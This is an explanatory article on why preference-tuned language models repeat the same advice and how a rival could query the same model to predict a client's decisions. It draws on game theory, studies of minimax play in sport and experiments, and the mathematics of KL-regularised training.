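# Loss of output diversity in AI advisors and their exploitability by adaptive opponents

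## What is an AI advisor, and who might want to predict it?

An AI advisor is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, whose recommendation a person or organisation follows, or largely follows, in a decision. Some of these decisions, though not most, involve an opponent, meaning a party that gains by correctly predicting the advised action. A company choosing where to expand, a negotiator choosing an opening offer and an officer choosing a convoy's road may each face one. Language models tend to repeat a few answers to the same question, and anyone can use the popular models, so an opponent might learn the advice by asking the same model for it.

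In a hypothetical case, a maker of kitchen appliances can afford to open in one new city this year, Leeds or Bristol. Its managing director describes the company to a chatbot and asks which to choose. A larger rival has the budget for one local advertising campaign, which will do the most damage in the city where the smaller company opens. The rival's marketing manager writes a plausible description of the smaller company and gives it to the same chatbot, with the same question, in a hundred new conversations. Eighty-three of the replies recommend Leeds, so the rival books its campaign there.

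The rival has used a surrogate model, meaning a model identical or similar to the advisor that an opponent queries to predict its advice. A rival that also revises its plans as it learns more, from further queries or from the smaller company's past moves, is an adaptive opponent. Companies have always studied each other's habits, and a rival could always hire the same consulting firm, but it could not ask a consultant the same question a hundred times without the consultant remembering.

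### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from a prompt, which contains the question and any accompanying instructions, documents and earlier messages. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Identical prompts give the same probabilities for the first token, but the random draws can differ, so two people who submit the same prompt can get different replies.

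If a reply opens with its verdict, a single sampled token can determine nearly everything in it. After "I would open in", the next token is probably the name of a city, and the sentences that follow mostly justify whichever city was sampled.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again sum to 1. Suppose the model gives Leeds 0.60, Bristol 0.30 and some third token 0.10 when T is 1. Other settings change the odds as follows, with rounding:

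| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Bristol | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Third token | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Changing the temperature, T, does not change which options are more likely than others. Lowering it makes the model pick the most likely option more often, and the chance of picking that option approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Programmers who reach a model through its developer's interface can sometimes set T, but people using an ordinary chat window usually cannot.

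The probabilities come from training. Developers first run a neural network over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts each next token well. This produces a base model, a language model that only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the kind that would follow on a web forum.

*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article on whether language models can do business strategy, strongly emphasises the bias that this training leaves. The model gives most of the probability to continuations that were common in the training text, so random sampling rarely picks the others. That would explain why the advice is conventional, but not, on its own, why a model would repeat itself. If the training text favoured Leeds over Bristol by six articles to four, a base model that predicted that text well would split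 its own answers at about six to four.

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good replies to sample prompts, and developers train the model to predict those replies token by token, as it learned to predict the original text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgements instead of example answers. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements by giving each reply a score. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. *Mean Articulation Machines* credits RLHF with making conversation more natural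 and reducing falsehoods that are common in the training text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the same kind of comparisons as RLHF, but without a separate reward model. For each pair of replies, training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF and DPO are both kinds of preference tuning, which trains a model towards responses that people or a reward model prefer.

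Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers. Any of these steps might cause diversity collapse, a large fall in how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other, and researchers have measured whether they do. Unless a client has a specially trained version, the managing director and the rival get their replies from the same parameters, so any collapse affects both.

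### Variety, similarity and predictability

The rival's count of 83 in 100 estimates the modal share, which is the probability of a model's most common answer to a prompt. Measuring it requires deciding which replies count as the same answer. For the rival's purposes, a hundred replies that all recommend Leeds are the same answer, even if every sentence is worded differently. With a hundred runs, the estimate is accurate only to within about seven percentage points either way.

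Modal share is also how often an opponent's best guess will match the advice if the opponent knows the exact prompt and has the exact model, but cannot see which answer the client will draw. That guess is the most common answer, and it will be correct 83% of the time if the rival's estimate is right.

All this concerns variety within one model's answers. It is easy to slide from there to the claim that different models resemble each other, or that an opponent can predict the advice, and neither follows. Say that one developer's model recommends Leeds in 95 replies out of 100 and another's recommends Bristol in 95 out of 100. Each has very little variety, yet the two are not at all alike, and a rival that queries the wrong one prepares for the wrong city. Now say that both models split evenly between the cities. They are as similar as two models can be, and the similarity does the rival no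 good, since even a perfect copy of the advisor leaves it with a coin toss. (A plan that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities is what game theorists call a mixed strategy.)

Predictability depends on what the opponent knows as well as on the model. An advisor might always give the same answer to the same full description of a client, yet an opponent could fail to predict that answer because it depends on an expiring lease the opponent doesn't know about. An advisor whose answers vary widely can still be predictable on the one point that matters, for instance if it suggests a dozen different launch dates but never one in August.

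### Five links

For the rival's scheme to pay, five things have to be true together:

1. The advice is concentrated, so that one answer to the client's actual prompt has a high modal share.
2. A surrogate model shows the same concentration, on the same answer.
3. The opponent can guess the context, or enough of what the client typed and uploaded to get the same answer out of the surrogate.
4. The client follows the advice.
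5. The situation rewards anticipation: the opponent gains by preparing for the advised action, and has the time and means to do so.

The rival benefits only if every step holds. If the managing director mentioned a warehouse already under contract in Bristol, the rival's hundred conversations left out a fact that could change the advice. If the board overrules the chatbot, the rival has predicted the advice correctly but not the company's decision. And if the rival can afford campaigns in both cities, it doesn't need a prediction.

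Some evidence bears on several links at once. Levina, a professor of technology and business at New York University, and co-authors (2026) report that across thousands of simulations, leading models almost always picked the same fashionable strategies regardless of the context they were given, a pattern they call "trendslop". Where this holds, the third link becomes easy, because an opponent hardly needs to know the client's circumstances if they don't change the answer. But the finding concerns broad strategies, on which management writing has strong fashions. It may not apply to a choice such as Leeds or Bristol, where there is no fashion to follow. A company also doesn't necessarily lose anything when competitors know that it follows a popular strategy.

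The researchers criticized the quality of the models' advice. In remarks that Fortune (2026) quoted in April, they compared the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" repeating what is popular. Predictability is a separate matter, since excellent advice can be predictable too. If the case for Leeds is overwhelming, the rival can work it out from a map and a census table, and gains nothing from the surrogate model. The surrogate is useful only to the extent that it helps the rival predict better than ordinary analysis would.

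The fourth link requires only that the client's action match the advice, which can happen even if the client ignores the advice. According to the Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), the investment firm General Atlantic has given an AI system called Ada a non-voting place on its investing committee, and Ada agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time. An outsider with a copy of Ada could predict the committee's decisions fairly well even if its members ignored the system. Getting a copy would be hard, because Ada draws on 45 years of deal data.

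### How far people use AI in decisions

No survey measures how often organisations do what a language model recommends. The best independent figures cover general use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 through established business panels, three of them run by central banks. It found that 69% of firms used some form of AI and 41% used language models to generate text. In a normal working week, 28% of the executives did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. In Britain, the share of executives who never used it fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. Executives across the survey averaged only 1.5 hours a week, but asking a question such as where to open a branch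 takes a few minutes, and the survey did not cover what they asked.

Consultancies and vendors, which sell AI services, have asked directly about AI's use in decisions. In August and September 2025, the Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 500 top executives about high-stakes choices such as market entry and acquisitions. Of these executives, 17% actively used AI at several stages of such decisions as standard practice, and another 42% used it for isolated decisions. The survey counted older forecasting software as AI along with language models, so the share consulting a chatbot is presumably lower. Only 29% said AI's main role was to extend or challenge their strategic thinking. Most of the others used it mainly for research or for help with emails and documents.

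When AI contradicts their judgement, 1% of the same executives said they tend to follow it, 16% override it, 27% take the matter to their team, and 56% go back to the AI to argue the point or rerun the analysis. The 1% is evidence against the fourth link only in cases of open disagreement. Advice can influence executives most when they have not yet formed a view, and these figures don't cover that situation.

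IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders between February and April 2026. 64% said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, though this does not show how many do so. The respondents also estimated that AI already makes 25% of routine operational decisions, the kind an organisation can reduce to rules, without human intervention, and they expected this share to reach 48% by 2030. In these cases the client follows the AI's advice automatically.

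Records of what people type into ChatGPT support the same conclusion, though in less detail. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, concluded that the product creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. According to the World Economic Forum's *This month in AI*, OpenAI's usage study of September 2025 found that 14.9% of work-related messages involved making decisions or solving problems. That category includes many messages that no opponent would care about. Opponents can easily get access to ChatGPT themselves, since more than 1 billion people use it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

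Military use has grown quickly as well. The Pentagon opened an AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it. The Pentagon had just added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists planning and logistics among the unclassified work that the military ChatGPT supports. An adversary can query the public versions of all three products, and how well they serve as surrogates depends on how closely their advice matches that of the military versions.

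Some commanders want AI to help them make decisions. In DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* (October 2025), Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, said he was trying to build models to help him and his soldiers make individual decisions. He meant personal decisions that affect the organisation and its readiness, and he gave no example of a battlefield decision.

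## When does a player need to be unpredictable?

The last of the five links determines whether the appliance maker should mind that its rival can predict its advice. This link concerns the situation, not the model. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can identify exactly which situations reward anticipating an opponent's actions. According to Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), the modern field began as an attempt to understand situations in which a player must keep an opponent from predicting its actions. A player can be a person, a company or an army.

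### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each hide a coin under one hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover both. Ben pays Anna £1 if the coins match, and Anna pays Ben £1 if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

A pure strategy always picks the same action in the same situation, such as showing heads every time. If Ben knows that Anna will do this, he shows tails and wins £1 a round. Tails is his best response, the action or strategy with the highest payoff against hers. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. It does have one in mixed strategies, in which each player shows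 heads at random half the time. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in the lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns what a player can guarantee. Suppose Anna must commit first and Ben sees her commitment before he chooses. If she can use only pure strategies, she loses £1. If Ben had to commit first, she would win £1, so moving second is worth £2. If the players can commit to mixed strategies, whoever moves second learns the other's probabilities but not which way the coin will lie. Anna can then commit to an even chance of heads and tails, which makes her average winnings zero whatever Ben does. If Ben commits first, he can hold her to zero in the same way, so moving second is no longer worth anything.

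Von Neumann proved that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for Anna's average payoff when she uses strategy *x* and Ben uses strategy *y*. Then

max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*

The left side is the most Anna can guarantee herself if Ben replies to her strategy, and the middle is the least Ben can hold her to if she replies to his. The value of the game is *v*. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states that an optimal strategy earns at least this value on average against any opponent. A player that uses its equilibrium mix therefore needs to hide only the result of each draw. In theory it could publish the probabilities, though that raises practical problems.

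In a zero-sum game, a player also doesn't need to guess which equilibrium its opponent has in mind. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that if such a game has several equilibria, Anna's strategy from one and Ben's from another still form an equilibrium. Few business rivalries are exactly zero-sum. The appliance maker's rival, for example, pays for its campaign, but that money does not go to the appliance maker. When the players' interests partly overlap, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, and playing its part in one may not guarantee it that equilibrium's payoff. The results apply most exactly to ambushes and sport.

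### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of what the player could have guaranteed. In a zero-sum game,

exploitability of *x* = *v* − [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)]

The term in brackets is the player's average payoff when the opponent knows *x* and plays a best response to it. For Anna's plan of always showing heads, this payoff is −£1 and the value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is £1 a round. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability from the opponent's side, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. The two definitions agree because one player's loss is the other's gain. Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero, the lowest possible.

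Published exploitability figures are not always comparable. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages over both players' strategies. If Anna always shows heads and Ben uses the equilibrium mix, the average is 50p, although Anna could lose £1 a round if Ben knew her strategy. Someone who takes advice needs the figure for their own strategy alone.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing a strategy against a few particular opponents can reward a program that takes advantage of their quirks but is still easy to beat. Exploitability assumes the worst opponent, one that knows the strategy perfectly. A real opponent has to infer the strategy from past moves or queries, and may get it wrong.

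### Four equal roads

A convoy must take one of four roads to a base. The roads are equally fast, an ambush would be equally bad on each, and the enemy can ambush only one. Osborne and Rubinstein present the same game, with numbers in place of roads, as an exercise called "Guessing right".

If the planner picks each road with probability 1/4, the ambusher catches the convoy 25% of the time wherever it waits. The planner cannot do better, because an ambusher that chose its own road at random would catch any convoy 25% of the time. If instead the planner's modal share is 0.8, the ambusher waits on the favourite road and catches the convoy 80% of the time. With *n* equally good options, the best response is always to wait at the most common one, so counting each ambush as a loss of 1,

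exploitability = modal share − 1/*n*

| Probabilities for the four roads | Convoys caught by a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 0.80, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 | 80% | 0.55 |

The ambusher catches just as many convoys whether the planner gives the remaining 20% to one road or spreads it over three, so a long tail of rare answers gives little protection. Suppose an advisor named forty different roads over a thousand replies, but named the same road in eight hundred of them. It would look varied by a count of distinct answers, but the ambusher would still catch four convoys in five. The extra roads also make the shortfall larger. If all forty were equally good, a planner could have cut the risk to 2.5% by using them equally often, so a modal share of 0.8 has an exploitability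 of 0.775.

The same formula applies to Leeds and Bristol if both cities are equally good for the company and the campaign would do equal damage in either. The rival would pick the right city half the time by tossing a coin, so a modal share of 0.83 gives an exploitability of 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33 of a well-aimed campaign's damage.

### Unequal roads

Now suppose there are three roads, and the convoy would lose one lorry to an ambush on the valley road, two on the bridge road and four on the mountain road. Counting losses is easier here than counting gains, so the planner looks for the mix that makes the ambusher's best result as small as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* sets up the contest between a defender and an attacker in computer security in the same way.

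The ambusher's average haul on a road is the probability that the convoy uses it, multiplied by the number of lorries it would lose there. If this product were larger on one road than on the others, the ambusher would wait there, and the planner could improve its worst case by using that road less. The best mix therefore makes the three products equal, which requires probabilities in the proportions 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, or 4/7 for the valley, 2/7 for the bridge and 1/7 for the mountain.

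| Planner's strategy | Average loss if the ambush is in the valley | At the bridge | On the mountain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the valley | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each road equally often | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

A planner that always takes the valley road loses one lorry a trip to a well-informed ambusher. A planner that chooses all three roads equally often has the most variety possible but does worse, because the ambusher moves to the mountain and destroys 4/3 of a lorry a trip on average. Their exploitabilities are about 0.43 and 0.76 respectively. More variety is safer only if it brings the probabilities closer to the right ones. Raising a language model's temperature pushes its probabilities towards being equal, and equal probabilities are wrong for this game.

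The right probability for some options is zero. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, an army has one plane and its enemy has one anti-aircraft gun, and the plane destroys its target only if the gun is at a different target. Suppose the three possible targets are worth 4, 2 and 1. The army's best plan is to attack the target worth 4 a third of the time and the target worth 2 two-thirds of the time, which earns 4/3 on average. It should never attack the target worth 1, even though the enemy would leave it undefended, because certain success there earns less than 4/3.

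### Why keep to the mix?

In the three-road game, the ambusher's equilibrium mix happens to be the same as the planner's. The ambusher waits in the valley 4/7 of the time, at the bridge 2/7 and on the mountain 1/7. Against this ambusher, the convoy loses an average of 4/7 of a lorry whichever road it takes, so the planner could take the valley road every day and do no worse.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that in every mixed equilibrium, all the actions in a player's mix give that player the same expected payoff. If one action gave less than another, the player could gain by shifting probability to the better one, so the mix would not be a best response. This creates the indifference problem, in which a player's own payoffs give it no reason to keep to the equilibrium probabilities. Changing those probabilities is dangerous only because the opponent might notice and respond.

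It also follows that when two players mix between two actions each, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs, not their own. Consider a sentry who may fall asleep on duty and an officer who may inspect. In equilibrium, the sentry sleeps just often enough to make the officer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If the army punishes sleeping more harshly, the officer inspects less often in the new equilibrium, and the sentry sleeps as often as before.

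Results like this have led game theorists to disagree about what a mixed strategy describes. The simplest interpretation is that players deliberately randomize. Osborne and Rubinstein agree that this happens, since poker players bluff, governments audit and some shops offer discounts at random, but they doubt that the equilibrium captures the motive. A child playing a version of matching pennies is usually trying to guess what the other child will do, or to mislead them. A tax authority randomizes to influence taxpayers, so it is far from indifferent between audit rates.

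In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that players can reach a mixed equilibrium without randomizing. Suppose the convoy has two equally good roads. Each morning the planner has some small private reason to prefer one of them, such as a driver who knows it well, and takes that road. If the reasons favour each road half the time, the choice looks like a coin toss to the ambusher, who cannot see them. The ambusher has small private reasons too, so each side strictly prefers the road it chooses. Harsanyi proved that as these private differences shrink towards zero, the behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Game theorists call the result purification, because pure strategies look like mixed ones. An AI advisor can also look random to a rival if its answer depends on details of the client that the rival cannot see.

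Osborne and Rubinstein object to explanations like this, in which hidden factors settle the choice. They argue that people usually give reasons for their decisions, and that it is hard to believe a deliberate choice depends on something that doesn't matter. Harsanyi's version partly escapes this objection, since the private differences in it matter a little to the player. Their other objection is harder to answer. If a manager's decisions depended on what he had for breakfast, a rise in the price of eggs could change how often he chose each action, and the other players' beliefs about him would then be wrong. They add that economists who rely on mixed equilibria rarely say what the hidden factors are.

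On a third reading, which Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger developed around 1990, the probabilities describe the opponent's beliefs. The planner picks a road for whatever reason, and 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 are the probabilities the ambusher assigns to the three roads. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that an equilibrium then predicts very little. The planner might take any of the three roads, since each is a best response. But this reading does show that the ambusher's uncertainty, whatever its source, protects the planner. It also shows that a surrogate model helps an opponent by reducing that uncertainty. Before the rival ran its hundred conversations, it might have thought Leeds and Bristol equally likely.

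Rubinstein had raised a more general doubt ten years before the lecture notes, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991). He argued that theorists do not use the word "strategy" the way they usually define it, which often causes confusion. He preferred to view an equilibrium strategy as a description of both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On that view, the planner's mix would include an account of how the ambusher thinks.

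*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* addresses the indifference problem by combining deliberate concealment with Harsanyi's approach. Each player thinks the opponent might find out its mix, and players have different private estimates of how likely that is. The paper shows that, in almost all cases, this modified game has an equilibrium close to the original mixed one in which nearly every type of player strictly prefers the strategy it plays.

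Suppose, in a simplified version of the three-road game, that the ambusher uses its equilibrium mix on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day it learns the planner's probabilities, though not that day's road, and plays a best response. A planner that always takes the valley road now loses 0.9 × 4/7 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.61 of a lorry per trip. A planner that keeps to the equilibrium mix still loses 4/7, or about 0.57. Any chance that the ambusher learns the planner's probabilities, however small, makes the equilibrium mix strictly better than every other strategy. For someone who relies on a popular chatbot, the chance that an opponent can estimate the chatbot's probabilities may not be small.

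### Where predictability is harmless or useful

A player with a dominant action, one that gives a better result than any alternative whatever the opponent does, has no reason to hide it. Suppose the appliance maker's new branch would earn £500,000 a year in Leeds without the rival's campaign and £350,000 with it. In Bristol it would earn £300,000 without the campaign and £150,000 with it. The company should choose Leeds every time. The rival will campaign there, but the company will still earn £350,000, compared with at most £300,000 in Bristol. An advisor that recommended Leeds in all 100 of 100 replies would have a modal share of 1 and an exploitability of zero. If the campaign cut the Leeds figure to £250,000, less than Bristol would earn without a campaign, the company would have a reason to mix its choices.

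When players want to coordinate, unpredictability hurts all of them. In a standard example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from attending their favourite together, 1 from attending the other concert together, and 0 if they end up at different concerts. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only 4/9 of the time and average 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 that either would get from joining the other at the other's favourite. Shared randomness can still help. If one public coin toss decides for both, they always meet and each averages 1.5.

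Promises and deterrence also depend on others being able to predict what a player will do. A supplier wants its customers to be sure it will deliver on time, and a government that threatens to retaliate usually wants to be believed. A tax authority needs to be both predictable and unpredictable. As Osborne and Rubinstein observe, it would like taxpayers to know its strategy, because a known audit rate discourages cheating. It would still want to keep secret whose returns it will audit this year.

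### How well people mix

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment that became a standard test of whether people play minimax strategies. Twenty-five pairs of people each played 105 rounds of a card game, and the winner of each round received five cents. In each round, both players chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose the joker, or if they chose different cards and neither was a joker. Otherwise the second player won. In equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20%.

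On average the players came close. In the individual results that Walker and Wooders reprint, first players chose the joker 36% of the time and second players 43%. But each player faced a single opponent, and individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%. The subject who chose the joker 72% of the time was highly exploitable, since the first player in that pair could win by choosing it too. The first player won 83% of the rounds in which they played the joker, but played it in only a third of rounds. The predictable player therefore lost much less than they would have against a best-responding opponent.

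The indifference property lets researchers test for correct mixing even when they don't know the payoffs. If an opponent mixes correctly, a player should win equally often with every action in its own mix. Walker and Wooders applied this test to O'Neill's data, comparing jokers with other cards, and rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 subjects at the 5% level, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Fifteen subjects' sequences of choices were not random, and 13 of these subjects switched between the joker and the other cards too often. This mistake is common among people trying to act randomly, and an opponent who notices it can predict the next move from the last one. *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (Brown and Rosenthal, 1990) had already found that several subjects' choices depended on their opponents' past moves, and that players came no closer to minimax play with experience. *Does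 Minimax Work?* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx, 2001), however, reported experimental support for the theory in two-person zero-sum games.

Professional athletes have far more practice and much more at stake. Walker and Wooders studied 3,026 first serves from ten major tennis matches, most of them finals. They divided the serves into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court. Servers won 64% of points when serving to the receiver's left and 65% when serving to the right. A statistical test rejected equal win rates in one of the 40 groups, where chance alone would produce two rejections. But these players also switched direction too often for their serves to be random.

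Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the work with nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates again fitted the theory, and women's fitted it less well. Neither men nor women served in a fully random order, although higher-ranked men came closer. Gauriot and colleagues point out that equal win rates are mainly evidence about the receivers, because a server is equally likely to win on either side only if the receiver guards the two sides in the right proportions.

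However, in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) rejected equal win probabilities across serve directions for most of the elite players they analysed. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, let the chances depend on the score and the two previous serves, and tested whole service games instead of separate points. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing serve directions better. Part of this gain comes from tennis scoring, because raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

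The estimate assumes that Djokovic would not adjust. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the improved plan to professionals because it is a pure strategy, which a receiver would eventually learn. They also calculated mixed plans that gain less but are harder to detect.

The best human results come from penalty kicks in football. A kick takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at the same moment as the kicker. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that success rates were statistically identical across strategies and that players' choices were independent of their earlier ones. The data covered 1,417 kicks from professional matches. A kicker's natural side is the one that suits his stronger foot, and goals followed in these percentages of kicks:

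| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

From these rates Palacios-Huerta calculated that kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5% of the time and goalkeepers should dive to that side 42.0% of the time. The actual rates were 40.0% and 42.3%. The test rejected equal success rates for three of the 42 players with at least 30 penalties each, and about two rejections would be expected by chance. Gauriot and colleagues criticize the method because it treats a kicker's penalties against different goalkeepers as one game.

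According to the same table, a kicker scores about 79.6% of the time in equilibrium, but one who always shot to his natural side would score 69.9% against a goalkeeper who knew it. The exploitability of that habit is therefore almost 10 percentage points. Splitting kicks evenly between the two sides would lower his scoring rate by about 4 points against a well-informed goalkeeper, because he should aim fewer than half of them at his weaker side. Professionals also face opponents who study them, since clubs keep written records of where players have aimed, while a managing director who opens one branch a year gets no comparable practice.

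## Does preference tuning narrow what a model recommends?

A base model that recommends Leeds six times in ten and Bristol four times in ten is playing a kind of mixed strategy, although nobody chose the proportions. Preference tuning changes those proportions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's replies more alike, both to a single prompt and across different prompts. Later researchers have explained why this can happen, and have found that in at least one family of models, supervised fine-tuning narrowed outputs more than preference tuning did.

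### What the training aims at

RLHF usually bases its penalty for moving away from the starting model on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt with possible answers *y*,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over *y* of π(*y*) × log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, π(*y*) is the probability after training, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on every answer, and it grows as they move apart. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

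average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. In the simplest case the starting model is the base model, though developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first. DPO is designed to optimize the same objective.

The best probabilities have a simple form. Suppose training moves a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, which requires the quantity *r*(*y*) − β × log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] to be the same for every answer, where *r*(*y*) is the reward. Rearranging gives

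π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever total makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the appliance maker is also considering Cardiff, and the starting model recommends Leeds 40% of the time and Bristol and Cardiff 30% each. The reward model gives 1.0 to replies that recommend Leeds, 0.8 to those that recommend Bristol and 0.5 to those that recommend Cardiff.

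| | Leeds | Bristol | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After training, β = 1 | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.003% |

With β at 0.1, Leeds's 0.2 lead in reward over Bristol multiplies the odds of Leeds over Bristol by e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4, raising them from 4:3 to roughly 10:1. The rival's best guess is then right 90% of the time instead of 40%. If the three cities were equally good for the company and equally easy to spoil, exploitability would rise from 0.07 to 0.57 of the damage a well-aimed campaign does.

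The penalty preserves a little variety. With β at 0.1, the starting model scores 0.790 on the objective, a model that always says Leeds scores 0.908, and the 90% mix scores 0.918. But the last two scores are so close that the objective does little to keep training from moving past the mix to always saying Leeds.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This means β values from papers with different reward scales are not comparable. Some papers also use β for the inverse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, and the 0.1 in the example would be 10 in its notation.

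The same arithmetic can make a model almost always recommend what only a bare majority of raters prefer. Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer the reply that recommends Leeds to the one that recommends Bristol, the difference is log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the model starts out recommending each city equally often, training with a β of 1 makes it recommend Leeds 55% of the time, matching the raters, while a β of 0.1 raises that to 88%.

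### Is the target itself narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect training would often reduce diversity, because under common settings the optimum itself puts nearly all the probability on one kind of answer. Other explanations often blame the training process, such as too little exploration of rare answers. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example where β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, which they describe as a common value. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the better one ends up e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

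Rewarding correct answers equally does not make a rare one as likely as a common one either. When a program scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0, the formula preserves the starting model's ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers, for any β. If one was 15 times as likely as the other before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the training process itself must have added some narrowing.

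β also affects which answer wins. In another of their examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. At the optimum the two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. With a larger β the familiar answer stays ahead, and with a smaller one the better answer overtakes it. A target with several likely answers therefore needs the rewards, the starting probabilities and β to balance, and GX-Chen and colleagues use that condition to design one of the training remedies for collapse.

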